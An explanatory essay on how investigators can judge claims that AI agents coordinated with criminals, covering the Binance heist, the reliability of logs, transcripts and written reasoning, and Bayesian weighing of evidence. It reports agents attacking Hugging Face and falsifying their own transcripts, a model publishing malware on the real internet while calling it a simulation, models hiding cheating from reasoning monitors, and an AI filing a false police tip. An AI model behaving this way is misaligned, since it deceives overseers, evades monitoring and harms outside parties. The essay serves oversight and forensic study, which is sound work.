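Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool installed a tampered program instead. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding exercise that contained malware. On 20 October they used his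 computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those machines had a permission that let the attackers run their own software inside Binance's systems, which they did nine days later.

AI therefore appears twice in the story, the first time only as bait. The AI coding tool that the engineer wanted in June did nothing malicious, and he may never have received it. Someone summarising the case from memory could easily merge the two appearances and conclude that a malicious AI had been inside Binance since the summer.

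Binance referred to "compromised internal AI tooling", which suggests hijacking. But it did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers had used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes. The attackers may have taken over the tool and changed what it did, or they may equally have used a stolen computer to ask the tool for help, as the computer's rightful owner could have done. In the second case, an impostor would have been using the tool in the ordinary way, and the weakness would be that it accepted requests from whoever was logged in.

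Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that the fake recruiter, the malware and the stolen passwords needed no AI. Segal was warning about the risk of giving a company's own AI tools too much power, which doesn't imply that the tool sympathized with the thieves.

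The AI could in principle be secretly loyal to North Korea, but that would not explain most of the known facts. The attackers spent months on false identities and fake interviews to get a foothold inside the company. With a loyal AI already there, they could have skipped much of that work. The FBI's evidence does not support the claim either. Its alert listed 628 cryptocurrency addresses linked to the theft, which can help trace the money but do not show why an AI tool obeyed an instruction.

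Binance's records could probably show whether the attackers hijacked the tool or simply used it. The log should contain the planted text if the tool followed commands hidden in a file or message, or the attackers' requests if they typed them from the stolen computer. A loyalty to the attackers would be worth investigating only if the tool had helped them in ways nobody had asked for and a clean copy did the same.

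## Whether logs and the AI's own words can be trusted

Binance's logs could show how the attackers used its AI tool, but only if nobody had altered them. Investigators who rely on records of an AI's conduct need to know who could have changed each one, including, in some cases, the AI itself.

### Who could have altered each record

| Record | Who could have altered it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
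| Independent network records, held by a victim, an internet provider or another outside service | The organisation that holds them, or an intruder in its systems | Which computers communicated, and when |
| Provider logs | The AI company's staff, or an intruder or agent with administrator access | Which account sent which requests, and what the model returned |
| Agent transcripts, the step-by-step records of an agent's commands and their results | All of those, and sometimes the agent that the transcript describes | What the agent did, and in what order |
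| Written reasoning | The model writes it, and training shapes what the model writes | What the model considered, and perhaps why it acted |
| Answers to questions | The model, under the influence of whoever words the question | How the model responds when asked |

The table lists records from hardest to easiest for an AI to alter. The most useful evidence of a shared plan tends to be in the records that are easier to alter. A network record may prove that an agent contacted a gang's server, but it rarely shows why. The agent's written reasoning may include an explanation, but the model under suspicion wrote it.

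The order can change in a particular case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got deep into the company's network, so we can't assume its records were out of their reach. They also gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that stored software packages.

Records are most convincing when two organisations hold them separately, because a forger would have to change both in matching ways. An investigator could compare Hugging Face's log of the intruders' actions with OpenAI's transcripts, which Hugging Face had no part in making.

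### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's July test. In at least 96 of them (about 7 per cent), the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering.

The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but good forgeries are hard to find, so 7 per cent is a minimum. They also found no agent that had deleted or rewritten older parts of its transcript, though they could not rule this out.

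The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The reasoning seldom mentioned deceiving people, and the agents showed little interest in falsifying it, even though anyone who read it would have seen what they were doing.

A falsified transcript is limited evidence that an agent has a secret human partner. These agents had no known human partner, yet about 7 per cent of their transcripts contained falsified material. In a similar test, finding such material could multiply the odds of a secret partner by at most 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14. An expressed interest in tampering could multiply them by at most 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Both limits would probably be higher in ordinary work, where agents have less reason to cheat.

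Missing material is even weaker evidence. Most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of the agents' activity, partly because the agents' computers had reset.

Names on the agents' message board were weak evidence of who wrote a message, since any agent could post under any name, and one impersonated another by accident. On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures. A signature shows that the holder of a particular digital key wrote the message, but it doesn't identify the holder. At least 19 agents signed messages, for a total of 429 signed messages out of more than 60,000.

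Agents other than OpenAI's have also tampered with records. Anthropic has published case studies in which one agent altered records and another mislabelled a transcript.

### Limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, so its judgements of motive are rough. It classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour as seeking information about the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check those classifications carefully.

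The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it used date from 7 July or later, so its finding that falsification was small in scale applies to about one week. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The agents' methods were improving during the week the records cover, so the tampering may not have stayed small.

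OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. One was whether the agents had collaborated with each other, but none was about involvement by an outside group. Instructions from outsiders would probably have left some trace in the transcripts, but the investigators did not set out to look for one.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, and the public version paraphrases the rest. Paraphrasing matters most for claims about intent, which can depend on a single word.

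The investigators could not use the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Without it, the investigators could not replay a scene with one detail changed to see whether the agent would act the same way. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

The investigators accepted no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Admitting this makes them more believable, but a company's power to edit a report about itself is still a weakness.

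They did test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, but OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the board messages.

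METR has since agreed wider terms with Anthropic for an inquiry into four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Reading it can expose misconduct that is hard to see from outside. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's reasoning as it wrote software. This could catch cheating far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two.

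Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on what the model wrote there. The pressure was accidental, according to Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

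In a similar Google run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and notes that the run was not part of any model Google released. The results show that reasoning can become misleading in this way, but not how often it does in products.

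Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's report that Argon's reasoning is normally readable. The model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, but this makes it worse at hard tasks. A long, difficult operation might therefore be easier to detect from the reasoning than a short one.

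An AI's reasoning can mislead without any sign of a deliberate lie, as an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5 shows. The model was doing a hacking exercise that its instructions described as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The model published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as part of the simulation.

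Anthropic later showed the same evidence to fresh instances of the model, one piece at a time. The fresh instances judged 79 per cent of it to have come from real systems, whereas the original instance had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent. The model could recognise the evidence, but in its reasoning during the exercise it nearly always explained the evidence away or ignored the question.

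Anthropic also replayed part of the exercise with stronger signs that the target was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real, just before committing to publish the software, rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went on to act outside the exercise hardly changed, at about 45 per cent. When it received a message stating outright that it was on the public internet, it stopped trying to publish the software by the original route. What the model wrote about its situation therefore had some meaning, but it was a poor guide to what the model would do.

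A model's reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the harm as not real. A monitor that checked which computers the model had contacted would not have depended on that reasoning.

### Why a confession or denial is weak evidence

Anthropic first said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

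To test how reliable such statements were, its researchers cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and inserted questions, as though someone had interrupted the exercise. The model's answers depended on the wording, and often differed between "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the model admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent.

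The model's answers also changed during the exercise. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of them. By the time it published the software, that figure had fallen to nearly zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real.

Pressing the model did not settle the matter. When it wrote that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the statement 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when challenged. A questioner could have quoted either the original statement or the retraction as what the model "really" thought.

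Leading questions make this worse. A model that tends to agree with users may confess when asked "You were helping the gang, weren't you?" and deny it when asked "You would never help criminals, would you?" The first question also gives the model a story it can use in a detailed confession. Repeating a question until the answer changes reveals little, as the American agencies discovered with al-Libi.

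Investigators can measure how often the AI confesses falsely by putting the same question, in the same words, to fresh instances of the same model that cannot have had any contact with the group. Suppose 40 out of 100 confess. A confession would then be at most 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) as likely from a colluding instance as from an innocent one. A denial is no more useful, because an innocent model and one trained to hide a loyalty would both probably deny the accusation.

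The AI instance that answers investigators' questions may not be the one that acted, in which case it can only interpret the records like any other reader. Its answer is worth following up if it includes a detail that nobody gave it and that investigators can check, such as the location of a file they didn't know about, because the file itself would then be the evidence.

### Anecdotes, missing controls and mental-state language

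*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that an AI's developers did not intend. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's teachers had often prompted his signs without realising it.

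Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has repeated some of these mistakes. It often relies on striking anecdotes, but an alarming transcript means little unless readers know how many ordinary ones the researchers left out. Many studies also have no control condition, so they cannot show whether the supposed motive made a difference. Researchers also describe models as "pretending" or "wanting" things when the evidence shows only what the models wrote or did.

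These criticisms apply to some recent work more than others. Anthropic's researchers used controls in their replays, comparing the model's behaviour when they added signs that the situation was real, signs that it was simulated, or neither. Wijk and colleagues counted behaviour across more than a thousand transcripts, which is much stronger evidence than an anecdote. But they also describe agents as excited and altruistic, and they rely on excerpts that an AI helped to select. The criticisms are a good reason to doubt those descriptions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the agents attacked Hugging Face, since the company found the damage itself.

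In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related objection to how OpenAI and others presented the attack. He argues that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story unconnected to how it reached its decision. Models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines, and they are more likely to write in that style when a prompt identifies them as AI. He thinks that using selected excerpts to suggest a conscious, malicious entity "borders on research malpractice".

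His objection is strong against anyone who treats a sinister sentence as proof of motive. It would apply equally to an agent that wrote about joining forces with criminals. But he got part of the case wrong. He first described the agents as helpers that a few main programs had created to divide up their work. On 1 September he added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate agents.

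Investigators can establish that agents coordinated without knowing what the agents were thinking. In one case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents on the message board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first appears to have dropped it. Investigators can check that the request and veto were posted and that no email was sent, even if neither agent understood the exchange as a person would. The exchange counts as coordination even though it may have happened because OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents.

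Another defence of talking about an AI's goals, offered by a reader of Newport's article, is that it can produce predictions. If agents falsified their transcripts because they "believed" a scorer would read them, agents in a new test should falsify them less often when their instructions rule out a scorer. The word "believed" is useful here because such a test could show that the explanation is wrong.

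### When an AI makes the accusation

An AI can also make accusations. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

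An AI could send the police an anonymous tip accusing a person, or another AI, of working with a gang. An anonymous message on a public website would start at F6 on the Admiralty scale, meaning that the police can judge neither the source nor the information. Learning that an AI wrote it should not raise the grade. The tip's value depends on what the instance had read before sending it, which the AI company's logs may show. If the instance had seen no evidence about the crime, the tip is worthless, however detailed it is.

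Companies also use AI to search their own records for misconduct, and readers can mistake a flag from such a search for an accusation. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs. A flagged transcript therefore had less than a one in a million chance of belonging to a known serious incident. The scan reduced the number of transcripts to review, as intended, but a flag from it is almost no evidence of guilt.

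### Keeping AI evidence sound

Investigators need to copy the evidence before anyone repairs the system. On 6 July, while dealing with a security hole that its agents had exploited, OpenAI replaced the system that held one of the agents' earlier message boards. The repair was sensible, but it erased the messages, and nobody can now read that board in full. A good copy would include the provider's logs, the agent's files and stored memories, its instructions, and the exact version and settings of the model.

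The agent should not have access to the system that records its logs. Whoever copies a log file should also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the hash to an outside body. A matching hash later shows that the file has not changed since then, but the file may have been inaccurate to begin with, so investigators still need to compare important actions with records from the other end of the connection.

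Accurate times make that comparison much easier. The transcripts OpenAI supplied had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. If an agent appears to have acted just after a gang member sent a message, an error of a few minutes could mean the agent acted first.

Investigators should record how they chose the material and what it leaves out. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included a break-in from January. Anthropic found the set only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anyone who removes something from the evidence should mark the place and give a reason, and an independent person should be able to see the original.

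The model must also remain available, because nobody can run the controls without it. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company may have good reason to withdraw a dangerous model, but it can keep a secure copy for investigators.

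Investigators should question the AI last, and only use copies of it, so that the questions do not become part of the record they are meant to explain. They should keep the full wording of every question and answer, including answers that do not help their case.

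## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

Investigators with sound records still have to combine them into a judgement, and someone then has to decide whether it justifies switching off an AI agent or punishing a company. Intelligence agencies teach analysts a method for combining evidence, but it has done poorly in experiments.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems to fit. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, sets it out in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It has eight steps:

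1. List the possible explanations, with help from people who have different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
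4. Remove evidence that does not help to choose between the explanations, and reword or add explanations where necessary.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that explanation. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, not just the favourite.
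8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion needs to change.

The most useful idea in the method is diagnosticity, Heuer's term for roughly what a likelihood ratio measures. For example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause a high temperature.

Heuer also warned analysts not to reject deception merely because they had seen no sign of it. He wanted them to keep it as a possible explanation until they had disproved it, or at least searched systematically for evidence of it. This is sensible advice about covert coordination too, as long as nobody treats an explanation as likely just because it hasn't been ruled out.

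The scoring in the fifth step can cause that mistake. Suppose that a gang has used a coding agent, that the agent writes worse code for the gang's targets, and that an official accuses the two of working together. Coordination is consistent with all three facts, while ordinary use has one inconsistency because it does not explain the bad code. Coordination therefore ranks higher, even if ordinary use is hundreds of times more common. Heuer told analysts to treat the table as an aid and to add anything important that it left out, so a careful analyst could correct the ranking. But none of the eight steps includes estimating how common each explanation is.

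### How the method performed

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, got half a day's training in the method and had to use it. The rest could work however they liked. Each analyst judged which of four invented tribes a captured man came from, knowing how large each tribe was and how common 12 traits were in each. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

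Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose that tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The training made analysts pay more attention to which traits distinguished the tribes. But only three of the 25 ACH users took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. In nine cases, an ACH user's final conclusion did not match their own table.

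The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that only five of the trained analysts followed its rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, so the experiment tested the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it. They can also object that real intelligence is messier than a puzzle with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to answer the second objection by giving 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included informants' reports graded on the Admiralty scale. ACH users'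 probabilities were no more consistent than other participants'. The participants were not analysts, and the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that ACH works better on messy problems.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule, which did not improve accuracy either. Adjusting people's answers afterwards worked much better. In the tribe experiment, changing each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts. Averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much, so some of that gain is less impressive than it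 looks. But averaging the analysts' figures also helped to put the tribes in the right order, which averaging random numbers could not do.

Short training can help as well. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 analysts to lay out a problem more clearly, and their answers came closer to Bayes' rule. He tested them immediately afterwards, so the benefit may not have lasted.

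The largest improvement came from teams using software. In *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020), teams drew Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what causes what, with a probability attached to each link. The software does the arithmetic and allows for evidence that shares a cause. On a problem about a cyberattack with overlapping evidence, the teams averaged 5.0 points out of 22 in the first week, compared with 2.2 for people working alone. The researchers were testing their own system, and comparing teams with individuals makes it hard to tell how much the software contributed. Even the teams missed most of the points, which suggests that people find overlapping evidence hard to assess.

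American intelligence agencies have also run an internal prediction market, in which analysts bet on future events. Mandel (2019) urged some scepticism about the claim that the market beat ordinary analysis. A market would be of little use here anyway, because nobody can settle bets on a secret partnership that may never come to light.

### An invented case

Suppose someone accuses a software company's coding agent of secretly coordinating with a ransomware gang. Investigators start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the accusation is true. All the numbers here are invented.

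The investigators find three pieces of evidence. Gang members have used the agent, but a gang of that size probably would have done so anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 1.05. A matched-control test, which changes only who stands to gain from the work, shows the agent writes worse code for the gang's targets than for similar organisations. They give that result a ratio of 20. An unnamed official says the agent is working with the gang. The investigators think an official would be three times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false.

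| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Contacts | 1.05 | 1.05 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Matched-control result | 20 | 21 to 1,000 | 2.1% |
| Official's claim | 3 | 63 to 1,000 | 5.9% |

Among accusations with evidence like this, about 63 would be true for every 1,000 that were false, so the investigators should put the probability at about 6 per cent. That is nearly 60 times the starting figure, but the accusation is still probably false.

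### Counting one source twice

A newspaper then reports that the agent is working with the gang, citing "a person familiar with the intelligence", who is the same official. The story would have appeared whether or not the official was right, so its ratio is 1 and the probability is still 6 per cent. If the investigators mistakenly treat the story as new evidence with a ratio of 3, the odds rise to 189 to 1,000, or about 16 per cent.

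The investigators would have to count the story as separate evidence if the reporter had seen a document or found someone else with direct knowledge. They also need to ask how the official knows. If the official has only heard about the matched-control test, the claim adds no evidence either, and the probability is 2 per cent.

People are bad at noticing this kind of overlap. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse. Before the Iraq War, much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him, so a reader who counted reports rather than informants would have been far too confident in his claims.

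Now suppose the investigators obtain an authenticated record in which the agent and the gang plan attacks together, each changing its plans in response to the other. They give it a ratio of 50, because even a genuine record might come from a role-playing exercise or from someone who ordered the agent to play along. The odds rise to 3,150 to 1,000, or about 76 per cent. If they had counted the official twice, they would have reached 90 per cent.

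### What else the test result supports

If the AI isn't coordinating with the group, there are several other possible explanations, and some of them predict the bad code just as well as coordination does. The table below uses only the matched-control result and divides the 1,000 false cases among these alternatives. Secret loyalty starts with a higher probability than coordination because researchers have trained narrow loyalties into models, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case of coordination.

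| Explanation | Cases before the test | Chance of the result | Cases that fit the result | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Secret loyalty | 10 | 80% | 8 | 1% | 20% |
| Unplanned bias | 40 | 50% | 20 | 4% | 49% |
| Ordinary use of a sound agent | 900 | 1% | 9 | 90% | 22% |
| Everything else | 50 | 6% | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The false cases produce the result 40 times in 1,000, or 4 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio for coordination is still 80 ÷ 4 = 20. But the same result also makes a secret loyalty about 20 times as likely as it was, and an unplanned bias about 12 times as likely. An investigator who announced that the test had made coordination 20 times more likely would be right but would leave out that unplanned bias is now about 25 times as likely as coordination.

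One result can support rival explanations at once. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* (Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado, 2018) reports three experiments in which people tended to assume that evidence supports neither of two rival causes if both predict it equally well. That is right only when exactly one of the two must be true. Otherwise the evidence can make both more likely at the expense of another explanation, which here is ordinary use. The error persisted when the researchers tried to correct it, according to APS's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*. A later study, *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision*, failed to reproduce the effect with 16 people but found it with 53.

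The split also affects how strongly the planning record supports the accusation. After the test, a secret loyalty accounts for a fifth of the probability that the accusation is false. If a secretly loyal agent would produce such a record half as often as a coordinating one, the record's likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 10, and the final probability would be at most 39 per cent instead of 76. To justify a ratio of 50, the investigators would first need good evidence that nobody had trained the agent to serve the gang.

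### Whether invented numbers help

Critics object that these calculations only make guesswork look scientific. No one has a list of past accusations from which to work out prior odds of 1 to 1,000. If the investigators had started at 1 to 100, the first three pieces of evidence would have given a probability of 39 per cent, and if they had started at 1 to 10,000, 0.6 per cent. Someone who wanted a particular answer could choose the starting odds to get it.

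The California Supreme Court dealt with a notorious example in *People v. Collins* (1968). Witnesses to a robbery had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a bearded Black man with a moustache, in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor invented a probability for each feature, multiplied them together and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was 1 in 12 million. The court overturned the conviction because the prosecutor had no evidence for his figures and had multiplied the probabilities of features that overlap, since men with beards often have moustaches too.

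*Collins* is a good argument against putting invented numbers before a jury, which may find them hard to resist. But the judges could identify the prosecutor's mistake because he had written it down. If he had told the jury only that so many matching features could not be a coincidence, he would have made the same error less visibly. Similarly, readers cannot tell whether an analyst who writes "multiple sources indicate" has counted one official twice.

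Some conclusions hold whatever the starting odds. The contacts hardly matter, and counting the official twice always triples the odds. The planning record is worth more than twice as much as the matched-control result, unless a secret loyalty could easily produce such a record. Investigators can therefore use rough numbers to decide which evidence to look for next, even if they don't trust the final percentage. They should publish a range along with the ratios behind it. "Between 0.6 and 39 per cent, depending mainly on the starting odds" is a more honest account of what they know than "6 per cent".

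### Standards of proof

How sure a court has to be depends on what is at stake. In most civil cases in Britain and America, a claimant has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50 per cent. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on that, but in 1978 the federal judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues in New York for one, and those who gave a figure put it between 76 and 95 per cent.

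The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence before it holds a state responsible for something as grave as genocide. If the case for intent depends on a pattern of conduct, intent must be the only inference the court could reasonably draw from it. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that these tests make findings of genocide rare by design. Courthouse News reported that Gambia's lawyer Philippe Sands asked whether the judges were "fully convinced" at the January 2026 hearings in Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar.

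At 6 per cent, the accusation against the coding agent fails all of these tests. At 76 per cent, it would pass the civil test. If the official turned out to know nothing independently, the figure would fall to 51 per cent and the accusation would only just pass. Even 76 per cent would not be enough for most judges in a criminal case. The accusation would also fail the international court's test for grave charges, since a secret loyalty would still be a reasonable inference.

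High standards of proof can protect a guilty party that controls the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, so the International Court of Justice allowed it to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, as long as this left no room for reasonable doubt. The court held Albania responsible because it concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. An AI company that holds all the logs is in a similar position, and a court could reasonably infer more from indirect evidence if the company refused to produce them.

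The court has also considered how much proof a country needs before it retaliates. In 1988 an American warship hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and refused to accept the attack as self-defence. A government planning to retaliate against another country over an AI agent's conduct should expect judges to apply a standard of proof at least as high.

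### When to act

Officials often have to act without meeting any court's standard, and they can work out how sure they need to be from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *C* the cost of acting if it is false, and *L* the loss from failing to act if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when:

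*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the rule is:

act if *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, as in a civil trial. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting *C* at 10 and *L* at 1 gives a threshold of 91 per cent, within the range that Weinstein's colleagues gave for criminal trials.

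Suppose that suspending the coding agent during the investigation would do 1 unit of harm if the accusation were false, and that leaving it running would do 50 units if the accusation were true. The threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent, so a probability of 6 per cent justifies the suspension. A permanent ban on the company or a reprisal against a state might do 100 units of harm if the accusation were false. If *L*, the harm from not acting on a true accusation, is still 50, the threshold is 100 ÷ 150, or about 67 per cent, and 6 per cent is far too low.

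The result is the same if officials face 1,063 such accusations, of which 63 are true. Suspending every agent would cost 1,000 and prevent losses of 3,150. Banning every agent would prevent the same losses but cost 100,000. The suspensions would be worthwhile overall, but about 16 would be unjustified for each justified one, so officials should not treat a suspension as a finding of guilt.

The loss from a suspension also grows the longer it lasts. If each week adds another 1, a four-week suspension has a threshold of 4 ÷ 54, or about 7 per cent, and the evidence no longer justifies it. A suspension therefore needs an end date, and investigators should use the time to look for evidence that could change the odds substantially, such as the planning record.

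The case for suspending the agent is stronger than the 6 per cent probability of coordination suggests, because officials only need to know whether the agent is safe to use. After the matched-control test, coordination, secret loyalty and unplanned bias have a combined probability of about 71 per cent, and in all three cases the agent is writing bad code for certain customers. The decision on a reprisal, however, depends on who was responsible.

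Counting a source twice can change the decision when the stakes are high. Suppose the harm from a mistaken military reprisal is 400. The threshold is then 400 ÷ 450, or 89 per cent. With the planning record, the correct probability is 76 per cent, which is below the threshold, but counting the official twice gives 90 per cent, just above it.

The rule leaves out important considerations. It assumes that acting would prevent the whole loss, and it considers only one action at a time, although officials could also limit what the agent can do or have a person check its work. It also treats the harm of a punishment like any other harm, but many people think it wrong to punish someone who is probably innocent, even if the expected benefit is greater than the harm. This objection is much weaker against a short suspension, which is a precaution rather than a punishment.

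### Who should judge

The accused company can usually assess the claim fastest because it has the logs, and it can switch off its own agent. But it may not realise that its agent was involved. By the time OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the victim had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

The company also weighs the costs differently from everyone else. If it bears the whole cost of a suspension but only a fiftieth of the loss that the gang's victims would suffer, then *C* and *L* are both 1 for the company, and its threshold is 50 per cent instead of 2. Even honest managers could therefore leave the agent running at a probability of 6 per cent.

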